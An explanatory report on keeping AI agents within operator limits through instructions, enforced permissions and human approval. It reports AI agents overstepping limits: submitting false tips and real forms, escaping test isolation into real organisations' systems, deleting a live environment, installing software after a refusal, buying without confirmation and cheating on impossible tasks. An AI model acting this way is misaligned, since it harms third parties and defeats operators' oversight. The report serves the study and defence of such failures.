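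In a similar case from Anthropic's report, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). PJ Media describes another case, in which a model was assigned to fill in a practice version of a government form. It could not get the practice version to work, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. In that case, the word "practice" implied the limit. A State Department official has separately confirmed that an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. An unreleased OpenAI model published its benchmark results on GitHub after OpenAI had told it to keep them private, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

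Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This describes the practice form well but the Philadelphia tip poorly, since the model faced no obstacle there.

When an agent breaks a rule, an observer can't tell from outside whether it ignored the rule or no longer had it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness replaces earlier exchanges with a summary, which programmers call compaction. The summary tends to record what the agent has done and what remains to be done, so it can easily omit an instruction such as "Wait for my approval".

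### The Missing Boundary experiment

Ying and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested what happens when a rule drops out in this way. They gave five models simulated office and technical jobs, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release. Every job had an acceptable way to finish, even if that was only to report that the agent was stuck, and nobody tried to trick the agent. A run counted as a violation only if the agent did something unauthorised that changed the simulated surroundings.

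The main part of the experiment was a full factorial, which tested every combination of three conditions: whether the agent was under time pressure, whether a summary that left out the rules replaced its text partway through, and whether it had a tool that could carry out the forbidden action. Six jobs, eight combinations, five models and five repetitions made 1,200 runs. Three follow-up studies brought the total to 1,800.

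| Rules still in the agent's text? | Forbidden action possible? | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | No | 300 | 0 (0%) |
| Yes | Yes | 300 | 28 (9.3%) |
| No | No | 300 | 0 (0%) |
| No | Yes | 300 | 165 (55%) |

The absence of violations in two rows is almost guaranteed, since an agent cannot do what its tools do not allow. The important comparison is between 9.3% and 55%. Time pressure had a smaller effect, raising violations from 49% to 61% in runs where the rules were gone and the forbidden action was possible.

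The follow-up studies isolate the effect of the rules more cleanly. On ten new jobs, all under time pressure and with the forbidden action possible, agents that had lost the rules broke them in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers repeated the runs with the rules left in place, they found no violations. On four of the ten jobs, they also tried a summary that kept the rules. It led to no violations in 100 runs, against 87% with the summary that dropped them, so shortening the text was not harmful in itself.

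In one job, for example, the operator asked for a plan to undo a failed software update and told the agent not to carry the plan out. If a preliminary check failed, the agent was to wait for the person in charge of the release. The check failed. Tencent's Hy4 model changed the live system itself with a summary that mentioned only the goal and the available fix, but asked the person in charge when the summary included the rule.

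The researchers deleted the rules on purpose and did not measure how often real harnesses lose them, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The 87% also comes from four jobs with especially high violation rates. The experiment does establish that a harness should keep the rules word for word, however much it shortens the rest.

Losing the rules affected some models more than others. On the ten new jobs, violations ranged from 30% of runs for Hy4 to 92% for MiniMax M2.7. One job was to review a queue of abusive accounts and recommend action without suspending anyone. Given the same summary without that rule, Hy4 asked for approval, while DeepSeek V4 Flash suspended five accounts. Some models evidently tend to ask before acting, whether or not the operator tells them to.

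The 28 violations by agents that still had their rules are the clearest measured cases of a model ignoring an instruction. The paper's results by job and model show that all 28 came from a single job. The agent had to recover a missing file using only one laboratory's resources and, if the documented checks could not recover it, report that it was stuck. It was forbidden to fetch the file from elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 8 of the 10 runs in which it had the rule and the opportunity, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 did so in all 10. Hy4 and GLM-5.3 Flash never did. The three models that broke this rule obeyed their rules in every other job, but here obeying meant returning without the file. This pattern matches what Anthropic calls persistence, though one job is limited evidence.

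Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Of 22 incidents with first-hand reports, six involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its scope, and in 13 the agent carried on instead of stopping. In a benchmark he cites of impossible programming tasks, cheating fell from 54% to 9% once the model had the option to give up. An operator can easily apply this by adding to each prohibition what the agent should do when it gets stuck. The library user might write, "If you can't move the booking, leave it alone and tell me."

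### How reliably current models keep to a limit

No published figure gives the chance that a current model will keep to a written limit in ordinary use, and the available figures measure different things. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, agents with their rules intact committed violations in 9.3% of runs on one set of jobs and in none of 250 runs on another. Even the second result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that runs an agent 1,000 times a day could see about 15 violations a day.

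A much smaller figure comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own Claude Mythos Preview model, which got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the model's safety documentation. A completion is one output of the model, and a long task may need hundreds. If a task takes 200 completions, a rate of exactly 0.01% would mean a violation in about 2% of tasks, assuming that each output carries the same independent risk, so the two figures are closer than they look. The smaller figure also includes only the violations that the monitoring detected.

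OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists, among the checks on its GPT-6.2 models, whether agents bypass explicit denials and whether they exceed their permissions in realistic work settings. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is checking respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Test results may therefore be a fair guide to which models are more obedient, even where they poorly predict how obedient a model will be in real use.

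### What an instruction can do that a permission cannot

The best argument for written instructions is that they can cover situations nobody foresaw. Permission to submit the police form allows an agent to send invented tips as well as honest ones. The instruction "send nothing that you have made up" forbids only the invented ones, and it also applies to the library's enquiry address and to websites that the operator has never seen. Nobody has to list those websites in advance or get their hosts to cooperate.

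O'Reilly's article points out that nobody can write reasonable rules for all possible situations, and that lawmaking would be much easier if anyone could. This is a strong objection to long lists of rules but a weaker one to a short instruction that gives its reason. If Anthropic's testers had written that the pages belonged to real people and that the model should leave nothing behind on them, the instruction would have covered the tip without mentioning forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 might not have drawn that conclusion, though, since a general instruction relies more on the model's judgement than a specific one does.

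The Missing Boundary experiment is also good evidence that instructions work, since restoring the rules ended the violations on the ten new jobs even though no software blocked the agents.

Bouke's model shows where this protection runs out. It divides the risk at each attempt into two factors:

chance of an out-of-scope effect = chance that the agent tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

Instructions mainly reduce how often an agent tries a forbidden action, and permissions mainly reduce how often such a try succeeds. Halving either rate halves the risk. If an agent tries something forbidden in 2% of its attempts at a task and nothing blocks it, the risk is 2% per attempt. An instruction that halves the agent's tendency to try would lower the risk to 1%, and adding a barrier that stops nine tries in ten would lower it to 0.1%. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined, the agent's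 surroundings let an out-of-scope action take effect.

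## Permissions enforced outside the model

When the library user writes "do not cancel anything", she relies on the model to follow that instruction. If her agent's login has no permission to cancel, the booking system rejects any cancellation request the model makes. Her Thursday booking then stays in place even if the model has lost the instruction in a summary or mistaken a stranger's text for an order.

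The harness can withhold a tool or check each request before carrying it out. A service such as an email provider can restrict what an account may do, and a network can block traffic to all but a few addresses. A check in the harness can use the whole request, including the text of a message, whereas a network filter can often use little more than the address. But a check on the email tool won't stop an agent that can also send email by running commands directly on the computer. Security engineers therefore aim for complete mediation, which means checking every access to a resource, whatever route it takes.

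### Giving an agent fewer rights

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the rights that its task requires. To move a booking, an agent has to read the library's booking page and write to one address. It does not need years of old emails, and if it cannot open them, it cannot leak them for any reason, including ones nobody has thought of. But someone must work out in advance what the task requires, and the agent gets stuck if that person leaves something out.

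An allowlist specifies the tools or addresses an agent may use and blocks all others. Like a list of allowed actions in written instructions, it rules out useful actions its author did not think of, but it does not depend on the model following it.

A credential, such as a password or a digital token, proves a right of entry. A token that expires after an hour is then useless both to a thief and to an agent that is still running a week later. For agents that have to run for months, *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a standing authority that software keeps checking against the owner's current rules, so that the owner can change or withdraw it at any time.

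Agents also need their own accounts. An agent that uses its operator's login has all of the operator's rights, and the service has no way to distinguish their actions. With a separate account, the operator can give the agent fewer rights, see what it did, and revoke its access without losing her own. Agents that run as browser extensions inside a person's open sessions lack this protection. An operator can set up a limited account only if the service offers one. For example, she can't give her agent a restricted library login unless the library issues it.

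### Posting one comment

Suppose the library invites public comments on a plan to close on Fridays, and the woman asks her agent to post an objection. She has given it a tool for posting comments and an allowlist containing only the consultation page's address. The library has issued a token that allows the agent to post comments until midnight.

The model reads the plan, writes an objection and requests the posting tool, supplying the address and the text. Before posting, the harness checks that the agent has this tool and that the address is on the list. Both checks are simple comparisons that involve no AI model. The harness then sends the comment with the token. The library's server checks that the token is still valid and covers posting, publishes the comment and returns a confirmation, which the harness passes to the model.

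Suppose the model reads that a local newspaper is also collecting views and requests a post there. The newspaper's address is not on the list, so the harness sends nothing and returns the reason to the model. The model may stop trying, ask the woman, or look for another way to reach the newspaper. If it finds one, a network filter with the same list can still block the post.

None of these checks covers the comment's content, so an objection with an invented statistic or an insult to the librarian would pass them all. Forty objections posted before midnight would pass too, unless someone has also capped the number.

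### Three benchmarks with the rules in code

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of an agent's rules ordinary software can check and whether the checks make the agent less useful. It calls such a check a symbolic guardrail because its result follows logically from program code. The alternative it describes is a neural guardrail, in which a second AI model judges the request and may be wrong.

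The researchers used three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In τ²-Bench the agent handles an airline's customer service, in CAR-bench it is a car's voice assistant, and in MedAgentBench it works with electronic medical records. The airline and car benchmarks came with written rules. For the medical benchmark, they had language models generate rules, partly from a formal analysis of what could go wrong.

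They judged that code could enforce 42 of 51 airline rules, 17 of 18 car rules and 34 of 57 medical rules, or 74% in all. Nearly all of these needed only simple checks. Before cancelling a ticket, for example, the software compares the name on it with the name of the customer who asked. Another check stops the agent from cancelling a flight that has already flown, a rule the original benchmark relied on the model to follow. Only five rules, all medical, needed more demanding methods, such as tracking where a piece of information has gone.

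The researchers then ran agents on the tasks, always with the full rules in the written instructions. In one condition, they also enforced the rules in code, except for ten of the medical rules, which required expertise the researchers did not have, and one rule that the benchmark already enforced.

| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, instructions only | Tasks completed, instructions only | Tasks completed, rules also in code |
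|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative user (50) | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

When the rules were enforced in code, violations fell to zero because the software rejects every request that breaks a rule. That result follows from the design, and it holds only if the code is correct and the agent cannot bypass it. The experimental finding is how often agents broke the rules when they had them only in writing. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, the researchers could not classify another 10% of runs, so the true violation rate may be as high as 30%.

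The agent broke enforceable rules most often in a version of the medical tasks that gave it two general tools for sending web requests instead of eight specific ones. It did so in 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of runs with a manipulative user. The specific tools reduced these rates to 23% and 62%, even with no rules enforced in code. This is some evidence for least privilege, although the agent also completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks with the specific tools (59% against 64%).

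In every comparison in this study, agents completed more tasks with the rules in code, even though people often object that guardrails make agents less useful. The gains were statistically significant on the car tasks and on the medical tasks with the same eight tools, but those on the airline tasks were small enough to be due to chance. The results are good evidence that enforcement did little harm on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it helps in general. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rejection that includes a reason lets the agent correct itself instead of finishing with the wrong result.

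An agent whose action is blocked needs an acceptable way to finish its task. Davidovich and colleagues ran coding agents under a strict permission policy and recorded a blocked action in 33% of 2,051 trials. Bouke includes their study in his audit of agent evaluations. Some of the blocked agents kept going until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. In those runs, the policy protected everyone else, but the operator did not get the work she wanted.

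GPT-4o and GPT-5 are no longer leading models, and newer ones may well break fewer rules, since moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 reduced the airline figure from 52% to 20%. But a better model only makes violations rarer, so a company that handles a million bookings a year may want the software to make certain errors impossible.

### Rules that code cannot check

Hong and colleagues sorted the rules they could not enforce into four kinds:

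- Rules about manner, such as a requirement that a medical assistant stay neutral.
- Rules against making things up.
- Rules that the agent must follow a set procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Rules that call for common sense, such as "do not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it", which requires a judgement about what counts as asking.

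The instruction "send nothing that you have made up" would have covered the false murder tip in Philadelphia, but simple code cannot enforce it because such code cannot check whether a message is made up.

Developers can sometimes replace a vague rule with a cruder one that code can check. Hong and colleagues give the example of blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing. Developers can also enforce a procedure by splitting the job among several agents that work in a fixed order, but this means rebuilding the system.

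The larger limitation is that these tests used narrow business agents. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found only seven with rules precise enough to check. Of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, none had such rules for the agent's work as a whole, and only one had them for individual tasks. An airline's agent works with one database and a short list of tools, so its developers can list what it must not do, but an agent on the open web reaches pages that its operator has never seen. The 74% figure may therefore be much lower for an agent that can visit any site.

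Many of the airline's rules also protect the airline, for example from improper refunds. Whoever writes the code builds in their own interests, so it protects a librarian only if the operator or developer also considered hers.

### What the audit of 22 incidents adds

Bouke's audit covers the 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of the incidents, the agent's environment let an out-of-scope action take effect. The other two were experiments whose designers had confined any effects to a test environment. An open internet connection contributed to 19 of the 22 incidents. Bouke describes these as connections out of environments that were meant to be isolated, but in at least one case the testers had opened the connection on purpose.

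These numbers do not mean that surroundings let through nine out of ten attempts, because people usually write an incident report when something took effect, and blocked attempts rarely appear. No one knows how many uneventful runs also had open connections. The blind second reading that Bouke arranged did not cover his classification of what had let each action through. Only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary use. The audit does show where a barrier would have helped, since an agent with no route to the internet cannot reach a stranger through it.

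Bouke's model separates how often an agent attempts a violation from the chance that the attempt succeeds, which he calls the environment's yield, because the overall violation rate doesn't show which is responsible. In an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that he cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another evaluation in the audit, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92%) but succeeded in only three (12%). The second model's lower violation rate doesn't show that it was better behaved, because it tried at least as often. If its operator moved it to a setting with looser permissions, violations could rise sharply with no change in the model.

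Only 23 of the 102 evaluations even partly distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones. Attempts and blocks are not fully independent, because a block can prompt the agent to try something else, but recording both still shows whether to change the model or its permissions.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In spring and summer 2026, agents from several developers reached real outsiders during tests of their hacking skills. Such tests depend heavily on permissions because developers often switch off other safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all ran theirs without the classifiers, or automatic filters, that normally block high-risk cyber activity.

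OpenAI had isolated its test agents from the internet, but they could use an internal service to install software. The isolation was too weak to contain them, and in July they broke out and entered live systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a comparison of the year's incidents, Raftari (2026) reports that they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and OpenAI called the intrusion a "byproduct" of trying to solve it.

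Anthropic's agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because the simulation their prompt described as offline had a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, models gained access to the systems of three real organisations, and in the most serious case they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. Raftari adds that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in sessions its first review had left out.

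In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three organisations, also through an unintended internet connection during a test by Irregular. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, but only after it had got in. Google has not published a technical report, so the cause is less certain than in Anthropic's case. OpenAI and Meta also blamed misconfigured test environments when their models reached the public internet during Irregular's tests, according to The Record. Four competing developers had therefore relied on Irregular to isolate their models from the internet, and that isolation was missing.

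AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* says that it did not expect them to use the connection against real people. They did so in 10 of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Those affected included GitHub and the volunteers who maintain an open-source project there. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people and not on a technical barrier. AISI had separated the agents from its own internal systems, and that separation held, although no agent tried to break through it.

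These cases call for different remedies. OpenAI needed stronger isolation. Anthropic needed to check that the isolation it had ordered was switched on, and it lists this check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. AISI needed to decide which parts of the internet the task required. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

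Raftari argues that a written statement of scope does not constrain software until someone translates it into accounts, network routes and permissions. Anthropic's prompt, for example, described a limit that did not exist, which gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the game. In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that capable models would necessarily escape human control. According to The Indian Express, they have since acknowledged that companies applied basic controls less well than the pair had expected. Apart from OpenAI's breakout, these incidents are evidence that organisations failed to set permissions, but they offer little evidence of how well permissions work once set.

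Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its agents' actions, but it has not reported rerunning the incidents with those safeguards on. It did test two newer models in a simulation of one incident. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still "at concerning rates", and always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Better training had reduced the attempts but not ended them, so the permissions still mattered.

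### Kiro and the engineer's access

Permissions can also fail when an agent uses access that was set for a person. Amazon's coding agent Kiro was using an engineer's access when it deleted a live environment in December 2025. The claim that Kiro caused the outage comes from anonymous Amazon employees who spoke to the *Financial Times*, according to Gizmodo.

Amazon attributes the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

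Amazon is right that the access was itself a fault, since a person or a simple script with the same rights could also have deleted the environment. The access made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why Kiro chose it. Companies give experienced engineers broad rights partly because they trust them to hesitate before deleting something that customers use. An agent that uses an engineer's account gets those rights without having earned that trust. If Kiro had used its own account with no right to delete live environments, the deletion would have failed and the engineer could have kept her access.

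Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems. That may well prevent a repeat, but it adds a human check on top of the permissions and doesn't settle how much access an agent should have.

### Permitted tools, unwanted purposes

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent at a university laboratory that had free use of a command line. After a second agent raised objections, the head of the laboratory decided against installing a certain tool. The second agent passed on a message to "stand down", which the first agent acknowledged. Six hours later, the head of the laboratory shared an article about the tool for discussion and said "continué", meaning that the agent should go on talking. The agent installed 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the list of the laboratory's existing components. It then tried a command that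 required administrator rights, which the computer blocked because the agent did not have them.

The permission held during the same twelve minutes in which the written refusal failed. This is a single case, but it supports Cuadros and Maiga's recommendation that systems store a refusal as an enforced limit and not just as a message. The laboratory could have done this by removing the agent's right to install software, which the agent did not need to discuss an article.

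Narrowing the permission is harder when the wanted and unwanted acts use the same tool. AISI's agents needed to download software, and GitHub is a common place to get it, but users can also write to strangers there. An allowlist of addresses that included GitHub would have permitted both. A rule that let agents read pages there but not post would have blocked the messages to the maintainer.

No such rule is available when the agent's job is to post. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post later apologised on the same blog, and it needed the same permission to publish both posts. Kaul and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an agent that may give refunds up to a certain amount. Its permission covers every refund below the limit, including any that a manager would have wanted to see first.

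Their proposed system, AgentBound, adds a check between the permission and the action. It combines the rights the owner has delegated, rules of conduct the owner has signed, and the website's description of what each action does, including whether anyone can reverse it. The strictest of the three decides whether the action goes ahead, waits for review or fails. The website's description could supply facts the operator does not know, such as that a form goes to homicide detectives. But the software still needs rules it can apply, and it could not apply "publish nothing unfair about a volunteer". An owner could have AgentBound hold every public post for review, whatever its content. Kaul and colleagues present a design and a framework for testing it, so we don't know how it would perform with real agents and websites.

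## Approval by a person before an action

An approval checkpoint holds an action until someone allows it. For example, every public post can be held for review. If the library user reads her agent's email before it is sent, she can make distinctions that a permission is too general to make, provided she uses her judgement.

An approval checkpoint holds an action, such as sending an email, until a person agrees to it. Someone who only watches the agent work must interrupt it before the email goes out, and someone who reviews the run afterwards can only apologise to the recipient. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a "watch mode" in Operator, an early browser agent. On sensitive sites such as email services, the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This ensured that the user was present, but not that they had agreed to any particular action.

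### Designing a checkpoint

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a scheme in which software always blocks some actions, always allows others and sends the rest to a person for approval, depending on how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The library user's agent might read web pages freely, never pay for anything, and ask before sending an email. Designers can also let users write such rules in advance, or let the agent ask when it is unsure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares these two approaches with asking about every action, using a simulated day in which a personal assistant takes 18 actions.

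A person can also approve a whole plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes a plan preview, which the user sees before any consequential work begins, from confirmation of a single step. For example, the user might see in a preview that the agent plans to cancel Thursday's appointment before asking whether Friday is available, which the user couldn't tell from a request to approve a single email.

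Approval requests differ in how much information they give the person. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four versions with 80 volunteers, each of whom approved or refused 12 actions. The first was a conventional request, and the second added the exact details of the action. The other two also included the relevant rules and the agent's earlier actions, and one of them organised these facts to show the combined effect of the steps. "Send this email to the library?" looks harmless, but less so if the request adds that it would be the sixth that day.

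Usually the operator approves or rejects the action, because she knows what she wants. A company can instead require a second person's approval, as Amazon did for changes to live systems, or employ people to respond to these requests, like the remote staff who support driverless cars. Amazon's Bedrock service lets the person change the details of an action before it goes ahead, as well as approve or reject it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

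If nobody answers a request for approval, the agent can wait, drop the action, or go ahead after a delay. The Singapore Consensus says an agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision, which rules out going ahead without an answer. Waiting protects the librarian, but the woman may lose the Friday room while the request sits unread on her phone.

### Five premises

For approval to make an agent safe, five things have to be true:

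1. Every consequential action reaches a person before it takes effect.
2. The request shows what will happen.
3. The person pays attention and is able to judge.
4. Refusing prevents the action.
5. The person's consent covers the third parties whom the action affects.

If all five conditions hold, an agent takes consequential actions only after a well-informed person has accepted them on behalf of everyone concerned. Any one condition can fail on its own, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

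### The eggs that nobody approved

Early in 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked the AI agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged it in to grocery delivery services without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. In his *Washington Post* account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the agent found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order and then moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his phone showed that he had just made a purchase.

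OpenAI's agent Operator bought eggs without asking its user, Geoffrey Fowler, for approval, although OpenAI's policy required it to ask before any purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and four fees brought the total to $31.43, the amount given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and that the company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

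The checkpoint's weakness was probably that the model had to trigger it. OpenAI says it aims to get the model to ask before finalising an action, which makes this kind of confirmation closer to a written instruction than to a permission. A harness that blocked any payment without a recorded "yes" would have held the order whatever the model did.

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, and it asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the time when it should have. For ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 product that combined Operator's abilities with other tools, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 91.0%, which would mean that 9% of actions needing confirmation went ahead without it. OpenAI considers the 91.0% figure an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as missing.

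The agent did much better on the most serious actions. In tests, it asked for approval before 100.0% of financial transactions and changes to permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI does not say how many cases it tested, but by July it seems to have made another unapproved purchase, like that of the eggs, much less likely.

A missing confirmation does harm only if the action is also wrong. OpenAI tested Operator without its safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

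Some systems have no step at which a person must approve an action. Wang and colleagues note that the financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records had no approval step between the request and the export. Some users also turn approval requests off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start in a mode that skips permission requests.

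These are arguably failures to install a checkpoint, which the harness could enforce. Enforcement works well when the agent pays through a separate payment tool. It is harder with a browser agent, because "place order" is a click like any other and the software has to work out from the page what the click will do.

### What the request shows

If Operator had asked Fowler for approval, it might have quoted him the wrong price. It reported the total as $19.68 instead of $31.43, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. In another test, it told him it had found an internet plan for $13 a month. The plan was $13 a month cheaper than his current one, and the agent had missed the minus sign. Fowler noticed the mistake because the price seemed too low and he looked at the web page himself.

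A request for approval can quote an action exactly without making clear what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that a problem with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One example is a short command that runs an installation script. The command looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the script.

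The obvious remedy is to describe effects in plain words. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, recommends that requests also show whether the user could recover from the action. Some evidence suggests that people engage more with requests they can read. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. However, people expect to make changes when they review a plan, so many of those rejections may reflect preferences about the work rather than concern about danger.

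### Attention and judgement

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval requests after seeing many of them. Each request interrupts someone who wanted the agent to save her time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user has to pursue her own goal and oversee the agent at once, and that her goal always gives her a reason to click "yes". Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

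Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August 2026. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were safe. To measure attention, a tester has to include a request that users should refuse.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

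Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing human approval with its own automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at stake, or a library user whose name is on the email. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been approving them faster from the start. Anthropic does not report how long they spent on each request. Even if real users were three times as vigilant, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

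OpenAI says in the Operator System Card that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time, so if confirmations alone produced the reduction, users must have stopped nearly every mistake they were asked to confirm. If they stopped only 13.6% of them, the reduction would be about 12.5% (0.92 × 0.136). A wrong grocery order is easier to recognise than a dangerous command, so the reduction for shoppers probably lies between these two figures.

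People can also miss problems when they are paying attention. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) oversaw coding agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which cause no visible error. They ran tests and inspected results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. The number of defects they found varied a lot between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she has checked enough.

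*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how well people can verify the work of an agent that operates a computer from a record of its steps. One difficulty was that users' ideas of what counted as correct were subjective and changed along the way. A checkpoint relies on the approver knowing what she wants when the request appears, but sometimes she works it out only by seeing the result.

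The most encouraging study is *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or misleading default settings. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, mainly because they were cautious and often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they followed the agent's path so closely that they noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions while doing so. Participants watched the agent work and could stop it at any point, so the result supports active supervision more than approval by pressing "yes" or "no".

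In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when it matters instead of approving each action.

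That is plausible for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but less reassuring for an email, which nobody can recall once it is sent. People also interrupted mostly for reasons unrelated to safety, most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

A better defence is to ask less often. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions that agents request through its public interface are irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would make eight requests per 1,000 actions, and a person might well read that many properly. Agents that post and send messages would need approval more often, since most of what they do to other people is hard to undo. But the library errand involves only an email or two, so asking about every message would hardly tire anyone. Approval fatigue is mainly a problem in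 long jobs with many steps, and Anthropic found that people are already less involved in complex work. They were involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, against 87% on the simplest.

### What a refusal stops

An agent still has its goal after a person refuses its request, and *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents by design look for another path after a denial. Suppose the woman refuses to approve the email because she has decided not to bother the library. The agent may then fill in the library's contact form, and if only emails require approval, the librarian will still get the message. In the university laboratory described earlier, the agent acknowledged a refusal but installed the tool six hours later.

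Operators often want an agent to look for another path after a refusal, because people would have a strong reason to stop refusing if every refusal ended the run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the company. An automatic reviewer denied seven of them. The agent then found a safer way in four cases, and stopped and asked in the other three.

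A safer way to do the job is hard to tell from another way to do the forbidden thing. Anthropic returns each denial to Claude with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the denial, which again relies on the model's judgement. As a backstop, Claude Code asks a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if there is nobody to ask.

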